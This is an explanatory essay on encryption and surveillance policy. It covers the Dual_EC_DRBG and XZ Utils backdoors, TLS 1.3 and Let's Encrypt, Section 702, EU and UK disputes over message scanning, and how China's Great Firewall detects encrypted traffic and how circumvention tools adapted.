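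The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG was in dozens of commercial products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in a widely used software library. To get government certification, products had to use the NSA's own values for two of the generator's parameters, P and Q. E-mails that became public in 2014 show that John Kelsey of NIST asked in October 2004 where Q came from. A colleague on the project, Don Johnson, replied that Q could have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly.

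NIST withdrew its recommendation within days of the September 2013 report. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) records NIST's explanation that the standard had not described the provenance of the points. The cryptographer Matthew Green expressed dismay in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) when RSA Security told its customers to stop using the generator, its own default. NIST dropped the generator from the standard in 2014. The mathematics had been public for six years by the time of the report, but critics had lacked evidence of intent until an insider supplied it.

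The evidence is still circumstantial. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that it holds *d*, and the September 2013 article did not name the generator. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to use it because it was so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the NSA paying a company to make the generator the default.

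Intruders then exploited the same design. Juniper Networks, which made equipment for private networks, added Dual_EC_DRBG to its software in 2008 with its own Q. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an analysis of the software, unknown intruders got into Juniper's source code in 2012 and replaced that Q with another. If they knew the matching secret, they could decrypt customers' traffic, including the American government's, until Juniper found the change in December 2015. The NSA calls a weakness that only it can use "nobody but us", but these intruders needed only to change a constant, and no test of the output could have revealed the change.

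### How engineers encrypted the web

The Internet Engineering Task Force, the largely volunteer body that writes many of the internet's standards, responded to the disclosures in May 2014 by publishing RFC 7258, "Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack", a short policy document edited by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. It uses "attack" in a technical sense that ignores motive, so engineers should treat a spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal alike if they collect everyone's traffic. It asks designers to mitigate such monitoring where possible, and explains that mitigation may only make monitoring more expensive, which is roughly what it means to constrain it.

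The policy influenced the next version of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. In older versions, a server could use one long-lasting key to set up every connection. A spy could record encrypted traffic for years, then steal that key and read it all, which made a database of stolen keys very valuable. TLS 1.3, which the task force published in 2018, requires both sides to agree on fresh keys for each connection using the Diffie-Hellman method. Some banks objected because they used the long-lasting keys to inspect traffic inside their own data centres, but the engineers kept the requirement.

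A better protocol protects only the websites that use it. To offer encryption, a site needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to its web address. Without one, a spy could pose as the site. Companies sold certificates, and site owners had to install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues them for free and automates the work. A site's software asks for a certificate, Let's Encrypt sends back a random string, and the software places the string at an agreed address on the site. Finding it there shows that whoever asked controls the site, so Let's Encrypt signs the certificate.

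In late 2013 Firefox users loaded fewer than 30 per cent of web pages over an encrypted connection, according to data that Let's Encrypt publishes. The share passed half in early 2017, reached about 80 per cent by 2020 and was still around that level in late 2025. Google's figures for Chrome, which has different users, were higher, at 95 to 99 per cent in October 2025.

Encryption also spread to messaging. A small group of programmers led by Moxie Marlinspike had developed the encryption method used in the app Signal, partly with American government money meant to support internet freedom. WhatsApp finished adopting the method in April 2016, giving about a billion people end-to-end encryption. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023, more than a year after the Burgess case.

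Snowden's disclosures were only one reason encryption spread. Apple's iMessage had end-to-end encryption in 2011, and the organisation behind Let's Encrypt was founded a month before the first disclosure. Companies also had commercial reasons to encrypt. Encryption stops internet providers from inserting their own advertisements into web pages, and Google and Yahoo were angry about the taps on their cables. Google had unusual power to speed adoption through its browser, Chrome, which from July 2018 labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". Volunteers and non-profits made encryption free and easy, but persuading one company was the quickest way to bring it to a billion people.

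James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in April 2016 that the Snowden disclosures had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years, and complained about the effect on intelligence gathering.

### What the police can no longer read

The NSA does not publish how many messages it fails to read, but American courts count police wiretaps. In the count that Matt Blaze cited before the disclosures, encryption never stopped the police. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* contains very different figures. The table combines federal and state wiretaps, and its 2015 figures come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016).

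| Year | Wiretap orders | Police met encryption | Police could not read the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Police therefore met encryption in about 30 per cent of wiretaps in 2025, and could not get past it in 93 per cent of those. The true share may be higher, since prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the orders. Police who expect encryption may also not ask for a wiretap. But encryption does not explain the whole fall in the number of orders. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, obtained 1,157 orders in 2024, when it was clearing a backlog, but only 416 in 2025.

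Judges approved these wiretap orders, and about half concerned drugs. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) pointed out that the count leaves out warrantless foreign-intelligence surveillance. The count shows that encryption works against an eavesdropper on the line, but here it mostly frustrated police acting lawfully. Police still made arrests using wiretaps, and the number of people arrested as a result rose 3 per cent in 2025, to 5,633.

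### Other ways to get the data

Much of what encryption hides on the network is available elsewhere. Someone watching an encrypted web connection can usually still see which site a person visited, when, and how much data passed, and the services themselves hold more. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the privacy community anoni.net, compares Signal and Apple. When a grand jury demanded a Signal user's data in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates when the account was created and last connected. Apple lists photos, e-mail and device backups among the data that an intelligence court can order it to produce. A message sent with end-to-end encryption may be stored in a backup that the company can open, unless the user has chosen to encrypt the backup as well.

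Police also hack. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for child abuse images, kept it running for about two weeks and used it to send tracking software to visitors. A single warrant covered more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. In 2020 French police put software on phones that used EncroChat, an encrypted service popular with criminals, and read the messages of tens of thousands of users. Governments can buy similar tools from commercial spyware makers. Hacking usually forces a state to choose its targets, but Playpen and EncroChat show that it can reach thousands of people at once if they depend on one server or one supplier.

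The simplest substitute is to buy the data. Many phone apps collect their users' locations and sell them to data brokers, companies that resell personal information. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies interpreted the ruling as not covering data that anyone could buy, and bought location records from brokers. In a December 2023 letter, which Senator Ron Wyden released the next month, the NSA acknowledged that it buys some records of Americans' internet connections. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but it did not become law. In November 2026 more than 25 civil-society groups were still asking Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole.

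Encryption standards cannot protect data that a person's own apps collect and sell. Meredith Whittaker's complaint that campaigners did not challenge corporate surveillance is much stronger against the effort to encrypt the web than against the 2000 victory over export controls.

### What Congress changed

Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected with a specific person or account. The agency still received about 534 million call records in 2017, under orders covering 40 targets. But it repeatedly had trouble keeping within the rules, shut the programme down in 2019, and lost the legal authority for it in March 2020. This lasting constraint came from one insider, the journalists who published the documents, a court and a legislature. Encryption had no part in it,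 because a phone company has to know who is calling whom.

Prism grew while encryption was making more web traffic unreadable to cable taps. It rests on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans by name without a warrant. The government's count of targets almost quadrupled, from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

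A law passed in April 2024 limited the FBI's searches but widened the collection. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, FBI staff must now give a written reason and get approval before searching the collected data for an American. The FBI's published count fell from 119,383 searches in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that wants tighter rules, told Congress that the FBI does not track every search. Under the same law, almost any business with access to communications equipment must now help the agencies, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

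Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The last day of that approval is likely to be 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

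Party politics contributed a good deal to the lapse. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump briefly put a loyalist, Bill Pulte, in charge of the intelligence director's office. By November the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the new Congress met, while Wyden was holding out for major reforms. A warrant requirement was among the long-standing demands. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add Section 702 to the annual defence bill. The proposed warrant would protect only Americans, so a foreigner using an American service would have to rely on its end-to-end encryption, if it has any.

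### The XZ Utils backdoor

As more of the world's security came to depend on open-source software, that software became a more attractive target. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools. One unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators suspect were fakes, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin, who had mentioned mental-health problems, gradually did so.

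In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a backdoor. The harmful code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and the instructions to activate it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that a reviewer would normally read. On some Linux systems, the program that lets administrators log in remotely also loads part of XZ. The backdoor would have let the holder of one secret key run any command on those systems. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, someone who found the flaw could not have used it without the secret.

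Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the PostgreSQL database and had no role in XZ, was running speed tests when he noticed that logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The bad versions had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers run. Distributors withdrew the bad versions within days.

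Openness let Jia Tan in, because the project judged contributors by their work without checking who they were. It also let Freund examine a program he had no role in developing and warn its users without asking permission. Juniper's customers could not easily examine its closed software, and the altered constant stayed there for three years. But Freund said that finding the backdoor had taken a lot of coincidences, and others like it may have gone unnoticed. Many researchers suspect a state was behind the backdoor because of the patience and skill involved, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

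## Plans to scan encrypted messages in Europe and Britain

End-to-end encryption keeps spies and criminals out of people's messages, but it also hides photographs of child abuse from the companies that used to search for them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring messaging services to search for these images anyway, which would have meant checking images on users' phones before encryption. Britain passed a law containing a similar power in 2023, and in 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups. Hundreds of cryptographers and security researchers opposed these plans, mostly in public, so the outcomes are a fair test of whether experts can stop a law in a democracy.

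States can look for images of abuse without misusing technology. The dispute is about whether they should search the private messages of people who are not under suspicion. Opponents say that this violates the right to privacy, while supporters say that a narrow automated check does not.

### How a phone can check an encrypted message

Client-side scanning means checking messages on the user's device before the messaging app encrypts them. The app turns each image into a fingerprint, a short string of digits, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. If there is a match, the app can block the image or alert the company or an authority. Otherwise, it encrypts and sends the image. The encryption still works, but it no longer guarantees that only the sender and the recipient learn anything about the message.

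The fingerprint has to stay nearly the same after small changes to the picture, such as resizing. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. A resized copy produces nearly the same 64 digits, so the program treats two fingerprints as a match if they differ in only a few places. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that companies have long used on unencrypted images, is more elaborate but also tolerates small differences, so both methods can match different pictures by accident.

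Fingerprints can find only images already on the list. To find new images or grooming (an adult approaching a child to abuse them), a company needs an AI classifier, which estimates how likely a picture or conversation is to be abusive.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on which method a service uses. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023) gives PhotoDNA's error rate as one in 50 billion, which would mean one false alarm every 50 days on a service that carries a billion images a day. If the true rate were one in a million, the same service would have 1,000 false alarms a day.

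Suppose that 1,000 of the billion images show new abuse, and that a classifier catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent images. It would flag about a million innocent images a day, and only about one flagged image in 1,100 would show new abuse. At ten seconds an image, about 350 people working eight-hour days could check them all. A large company could afford that, but its staff would see all those innocent people's private pictures, many of them probably family photographs of children.

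The scientists' objection about errors is therefore strong for new images and grooming but much weaker for known images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* points out that critics predicted a flood of false alarms from PhotoDNA years ago and that it never came. But even a correct match does not always identify an abuser. EDRi's *fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023), from a network of digital-rights groups, cites a sample of 150 accounts reported for sharing abuse material. Meta estimated that 75 per cent of the users had not meant to harm a child and had shared it for reasons such as outrage or a bad joke.

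### Apple's abandoned plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos against such a list before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 of its photos matched. Staff would then review those photos and report confirmed cases. If one photo in a million matched by accident, and these errors were independent, an account with 10,000 photos would have about a 1 per cent chance of one false match and practically no chance of 30. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

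People could also try to cause errors deliberately. Within two weeks, a programmer had extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's operating system, and others had made pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a separate check on its servers would catch such false matches. ITPro's *More than 90 global privacy groups urge Apple to abandon CSAM surveillance* describes the wider opposition. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

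Fourteen researchers, including Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and Matt Blaze, set out the general objection in October 2021 in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues). They made several arguments:

- The software would work equally well with a list of protest posters. Only policy limits the list to child abuse, and users cannot check what is on it because they see only fingerprints.
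- Offenders would have the scanner on their own phones, so they could alter an image until it passed.
- Someone could make an innocent-looking image that matches the list and send it to a person they wanted to get into trouble.
- Checking every device without suspicion amounts to bulk interception, even if the search takes place on the phone.

The experiments with Apple's software support the technical points about evasion and forged matches. The argument about protest posters is a prediction about governments, and Apple came to share it. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, the company wrote that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance. Persuading Apple was probably the experts' most direct success, but the company sells its phones partly on privacy, and no government had publicly ordered the plan.

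### The case for scanning

Survivors of recorded abuse live with knowing that strangers are still sharing the pictures. Phoenix 11, a group of survivors, replied to one of the scientists' open letters in *We Are Those Children*, saying that, as far as they could tell, its drafters had not consulted any survivors. Matching known images is aimed at this harm. When a service adopts end-to-end encryption, the company can no longer do the matching on its own servers. A warrant does not solve the problem, because the police first need to know whom to suspect, and even with a warrant, encryption now often defeats American wiretaps.

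The child-protection groups also dispute the word "surveillance". ECLAG (2023), an alliance that campaigned for the European law, argues that comparing fingerprints is not reading messages, and that more than 200 companies already use detection technology. Under the Commission's proposal, a service would have had to try to reduce the risk in other ways before it could receive a detection order. The order would have covered only the high-risk part of the service, which would have used tools that a new EU agency had assessed.

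Not all technical experts oppose scanning. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at GCHQ and its cyber-security centre, wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be done safely in many situations. Apple's plan also partly addressed the problem of the secret list. It would have used only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, so that no single government could secretly add its own. A parliament could still pass a law to widen the list.

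Supporters want legislation because voluntary efforts to detect abuse are uneven, and a company that does not look for abuse avoids the cost of finding it. According to a 2026 note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, voluntary detection has helped to identify and rescue victims.

### How Europe dropped compulsory scanning

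The Commission's proposal, published on 11 May 2022, would have let authorities order any messaging service, encrypted or not, to look for known images, new images and grooming. In July 2023 more than 300 scientists warned against it in EDRi's *Open letter* (2023). The commissioner responsible, Ylva Johansson, replied that the law did not prescribe a particular technology. Scientists answered in Euronews' *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns* (2023) that no technology could reliably detect new images or grooming. That November the European Parliament adopted a position that protected end-to-end encryption and required a judicial authority to approve detection orders.

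The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took two more years. A law like this needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four or more states with over 35 per cent of the population can therefore block it. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency writes the drafts, and several presidencies failed to find a majority:

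| Presidency | Main idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, first half of 2024 | Users must accept scanning if they want to send images | No majority |
| Hungary, second half of 2024 | Compulsory scanning for known images only | No agreement on 6 December |
| Denmark, July 2025 | Compulsory scanning of images and links, including on encrypted services | Denmark gives up in the autumn |
| Denmark, November 2025 | No compulsory scanning; voluntary scanning becomes permanent | Council adopts it on 26 November |

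Nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries opposed the July 2025 draft in a letter reported in Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. Meredith Whittaker said Signal would leave Europe rather than scan messages. In October, Germany, which has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, ruled out scanning messages without suspicion. By 5 November, Denmark's new plan had broad support and no opposition among member states' ambassadors, according to a leaked German cable, *3003rd COREPER (Part 2) meeting of 5 November 2025* (2025).

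The immediate cause of Denmark's retreat was strong opposition from several governments. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) also cites concerns about data-protection law and mass surveillance. The scientists' earlier letters had not persuaded the Commission to withdraw its plan, and successive presidencies had kept proposing compulsory scanning.

The experts helped give the reluctant states their reasons. In October 2024 the Dutch government declined to support the Hungarian draft after its own intelligence service warned that scanning software on every phone would endanger the country's digital security. *Bugs in Our Pockets* makes the same argument, but it carried more weight coming from a service that itself carries out surveillance. Lawyers also mattered. The Council's legal service had advised in 2023 that the detection orders risked violating the core of the right to privacy, and the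 German Bar Association opposed them. Signal's threat added publicity, but there is little evidence that it changed any government's vote.

### The dispute over voluntary scanning

European privacy law normally stops companies from searching private messages. Since August 2021, a temporary exemption has let them look for child abuse if they choose, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. EU governments want to make the exemption permanent. The European Parliament wants searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval.

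In November 2025, 18 academics warned that voluntary scanning also endangered basic rights. heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that the Italian government feared scanning would be extended to other crimes. On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted by 311 to 228 against prolonging the exemption, and it lapsed on 3 April. The governments then revived it through a second reading, where Parliament can reject a text only with a majority of all its members, or 361 votes. A new exemption, which expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, took effect in the summer and runs until 3 April 2028.

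By June 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed that the permanent law would not require any company to decrypt data or create access to end-to-end encrypted data. That wording did not settle whether companies could choose to scan encrypted messages. In late November, the Irish presidency proposed in a paper to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could allow client-side scanning after all.

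The ambassadors were due to vote on a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. The day before, nearly 600 scientists urged them to abandon scanning without suspicion, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The ambassadors' meeting did not break the deadlock. The seventh round of negotiations with Parliament, on 8 December, ended without a deal, as the Belgian broadcaster BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* confirms. According to Breyer's *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* (2026), the governments insisted on permanent scanning without suspicion and rejected an offer to keep the temporary exemption until 2028 and pass the undisputed parts of the law.

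The scientists opposed compulsory and voluntary scanning on similar grounds, but they succeeded only against compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, where enough governments agreed with them to block the law. They had no blocking minority against voluntary scanning. A German cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), listed at least nine governments that wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, and several others that wanted a narrower version. Only Parliament has held out. One of its negotiators, Markéta Gregorová, gave as a reason in Rudl (2026), *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, that any text that allows mass surveillance would fail in court.

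### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. While the bill was in Parliament, Signal said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would refuse to comply even if that meant being blocked. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where it was technically feasible. The power stayed in the law, so the companies and experts had won a promise that a later government could drop.

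The dispute with Apple involved an older law, the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. Under it, the home secretary can, with a judge's approval, order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data, and the company may not reveal the order. In January 2025 Apple received an order covering Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups and photos end to end. The Washington Post, which revealed the order on 7 February, reported that it applied to users worldwide.

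Apple refused to build a backdoor. On 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it off. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance complaints. The tribunal rejected the Home Office's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

Apple's withdrawal of the setting gave the British government much of what it wanted within Britain. Without the setting, Apple can open most iCloud backups when the law requires it. Users who had cared enough to turn it on lost that protection.

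Members of the US Congress from both parties protested against the demand for worldwide access, and President Trump compared the order to something China would do. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second order in September, covering only British users' data. Apple is not allowed to disclose such an order without permission and the Home Office does not comment on individual orders, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the second order remained in force in 2026.

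American pressure was probably the main reason that Britain narrowed its demand, since the second order covered only British users. More than a hundred security experts, companies and civil-society groups had also asked the Home Office to withdraw the first order, but their technical objections applied equally to the second. Whoever told the Washington Post about the first order may have done more than any of them, because Congress could not have protested against an order it did not know about.

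In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley announced in July 2026 that the STOP CSAM Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The act, as introduced in 2025, would make it easier for victims to sue online services over abuse material. Opponents fear that companies would weaken their encryption to avoid lawsuits, although the act does not order anyone to scan. In early December it was unclear whether the final bill would include the act. Mullin (2026) objected in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* that a must-pass bill leaves little room for debate or changes.

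### Whether the security argument is enough

Since the fight over key escrow, opponents of government access have mostly argued that it makes everyone less secure. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, argues that they need other arguments too. Some cryptographers are working on protocols that would give the police lawful access without weakening everyone else's protection. If such a protocol worked, opponents who relied only on security would have no objection left.

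Monteiro finds the argument incomplete even if that research fails. A government could try to offset the added risk elsewhere, for example with stricter legal conditions for interception. The argument is also hard to reconcile with opponents' views on police hacking. In 2016 the FBI dropped its attempt to make Apple help unlock a terrorist's iPhone because a third party had found a way in. Many opponents of backdoors accept this kind of hacking, although it gives the police a reason to leave software flaws unrepaired. When the same experts criticised Apple's scanning plan, they objected to the search itself as well as to the security risks. Monteiro does not say what a fuller account of privacy would look like.

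In the European dispute, the security argument was useful against compulsory scanning because it could persuade agencies that have no general objection to surveillance, such as the Dutch intelligence service. It is much less useful against voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages, which companies can already read. Opponents of voluntary scanning have to argue, as the German Bar Association does, that nobody should search a person's messages until the authorities have a concrete suspicion and a judge's order.

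## China's internet filter and the tools for getting around it

European scientists could oppose message scanning with open letters because their governments needed votes to pass it. People in China who object to censorship have no parliament to persuade, so technical opposition there mostly consists of software. Since 2003 the government has run a filter, known as the Great Firewall, that stops people in China from reaching many foreign websites. Volunteers, academics and some companies build tools to get past it. The government's controls fit the definition of misuse because they deny people the basic right to receive information, though the government describes them as a sovereign right.

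In 1996 John Perry Barlow expected China's "guard posts" to fail soon. Thirty years later, tools for getting around the filter still work for many people who look for them, but most people in China do not use them.

### How the filter works

The economists Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that the filter blocked 12 of the world's 100 busiest websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, and nine of the top 20 news sites. It relies on three main methods:

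- False addresses: before a browser can open a site, it has to look up the site's numerical address. The filter watches for lookups of banned names and answers with a false address.
- Blocked destinations: the filter discards all traffic to certain numerical addresses.
- Traffic inspection: deep packet inspection equipment examines traffic in transit and can slow or block it by type. Even on an encrypted connection, a browser usually sends the site's name unencrypted at the start, so the equipment can read the name and cut the connection.

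The filter blocks only foreign sites. Chinese news outlets censor themselves or follow orders from the Communist Party's propaganda department, and social networks such as Weibo and WeChat filter keywords and delete posts. Tools for getting around the filter give users access to foreign sites but do not restore posts that Chinese networks have deleted.

### Disguising the traffic

A virtual private network (VPN) gets round all three methods by sending a user's traffic, encrypted, to a server abroad that fetches the sites. Tor, a free network, passes the traffic through three volunteers' computers, so that no single volunteer can tell both who the user is and what they are reading. In either case the filter detects only a connection to a foreign computer, but it can block that computer after identifying it as a VPN server or part of Tor. Tor publishes a list of most of its computers, which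 makes them easy to block, so volunteers also run unlisted ones.

By 2012 the filter could find the unlisted computers too. Tor opened its connections with an unusual list of encryption methods. When the filter detected that list, it contacted the foreign computer itself and blocked that computer if it answered as Tor would.

Shadowsocks, which a Chinese programmer released in the same year, leaves no such pattern because it encrypts everything from the first byte. In August 2015 the programmer, known as clowwindy, reported a police demand to stop working on it and remove the code. Other people had copies and continued the project, much as one would expect from Eric Hughes's manifesto. From May 2019 the filter picked out likely Shadowsocks connections by the length and randomness of their first message, then probed the servers. Developers changed the servers' responses so that probes revealed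 nothing, and from September 2020 the improved versions worked for over a year.

### How the filter recognised random data

On 6 November 2021, two days before a major Communist Party meeting, users in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped working. This time the filter was blocking connections without probing the servers first. Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out how it did this by sending test messages from rented computers in Beijing to servers in San Francisco, and published their findings in 2023 in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*.

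A byte is eight binary digits. In encrypted data each digit is as likely to be a 1 as a 0, so a byte contains four ones on average. In a message of 50 encrypted bytes, the average falls between 3.4 and 4.6 about 99.7 per cent of the time. Most other traffic has a lower average. The message the Chrome browser sends to open a secure connection averages only 1.56 ones per byte.

The researchers first sent messages that repeated a single byte a hundred times. Of the 256 possible bytes, 40 led to blocking, and all 40 had exactly four ones among their eight bits. The filter then allowed messages that repeated a byte with seven ones or a byte with a single one, but blocked messages that alternated the two, which average four ones per byte. Further tests placed the limits of the blocked range at averages of 3.4 and 4.6.

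There are 70 bytes with exactly four ones, so 30 of them had escaped. All 30 stand for printable characters, meaning the letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard. The filter needs separate rules for these because counting ones does not reliably separate text from encrypted data. English text averages roughly 3.6 ones per byte, which is inside the limits. The filter therefore allows a connection if its first message meets any of these conditions:

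- It averages 3.4 ones per byte or fewer, or 4.6 or more.
- Its first six bytes are printable characters.
- More than half of its bytes are printable characters.
- It contains more than 20 printable characters in a row.
- It begins like ordinary web traffic, encrypted or unencrypted.

Text in Chinese characters gets no exemption of its own.

The filter blocked 26.3 per cent of connections that met none of the conditions, apparently at random. After each block, it discarded everything the user sent to the same port of that server for up to three minutes. Someone who opened ten connections had about a 5 per cent chance of getting all ten through, so blocking about a quarter was enough to make a tool nearly useless.

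The filter also applied these rules to only a small share of foreign addresses. Of the 5.5 million that the researchers tested, 98 per cent were unaffected. The rest belonged to companies that rent out servers, where people tend to run circumvention tools. Both restrictions reduce accidental blocking. Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, without blocking any, and found that about 0.6 per cent matched. Most of these were probably innocent traffic.

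The researchers made the first details public ten days after the blocking began. On 13 January 2022 they gave developers a simple fix, which changes the first few bytes into printable characters or the opening of ordinary web traffic. The developers of three tools had added it by the next day. A second fix, available from October 2022, changes the average number of ones per byte. For example, a message of 100 bytes with 400 ones averages four. Adding 18 bytes of all ones brings it to 544 ones in 118 bytes, an average of 4.61, which is just outside the limits. The program then shuffles all the digits in an order that only the user and the server can work out, so the added ones do not stand out.

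Both fixes still worked in February 2023. The developers of Outline, a tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, reported that the number of Outline servers had doubled since they adopted their fix. In slides for a later talk, Wu dated the end of this kind of blocking to 15 March 2023. Why it ended is unclear, but in October 2022, shortly before a party congress, the filter had already begun blocking tools that imitate ordinary encrypted web traffic. Some newer tools, such as REALITY, respond by passing any unrecognised visitor on to a real website, so a probe finds nothing unusual.

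The developers' success was temporary, and they had to keep working to maintain it. They also benefited from the government's restraint. Chen and Yang point out that the government can disrupt the tools much more thoroughly, as it does with some cheaper VPNs during the annual session of parliament. They think it usually holds back because many businesses in China need VPNs.

### How many people want to get past the filter

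Before their experiment, the economists Chen and Yang found estimates that about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought circumvention tools. The tools cost at most $25 a month, and no law then explicitly covered their use. Chen and Yang gave a tool away to find out whether easier access would change what people read.

In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities without mentioning censorship. They set aside 331 who already had a tool and divided the remaining 1,476 at random:

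| | No encouragement | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 185 | 328 |
| Free tool for 18 months | 313 | 650 |

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news sites. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition, which the filter blocked. The tool recorded which foreign sites students visited, with their knowledge and under anonymous numbers.

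Fifty-five per cent of the students who received only the free tool activated it. By comparison, 86 per cent of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Even among active users in the tool-only group, fewer than 5 per cent regularly visited foreign news sites.

The newsletters did little to change this, but the quizzes worked. Encouraged students were 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool. After the quizzes ended, they still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the New York Times than students given only the tool, averaged over everyone offered the tool. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media did not cover, their reading time was 157 per cent above usual. When the free period ended, about 23 per cent paid to keep the tool.

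Reading uncensored news also made students more pessimistic about China's economy, more critical of the government and more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest. When one student actively read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small for the news to spread through the student population, even if many more students had free access, but that the news would reach every student if they all received the encouragement as well.

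Fear probably does not explain the low interest, since a frightened student would not have visited a banned site for $2.50. However, most participants attended an elite university, about a quarter dropped out before the last survey, and the experiment ended in 2017, before the recent pressure on users.

Losing a favourite site can motivate people to evade the filter more than free access does. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts (2018) on what happened after the government suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Of the users posting from China, 53 per cent carried on, which they could do only by evading the filter. One VPN rose in a day from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China, and people there opened new Twitter accounts at more than seven times the previous rate.

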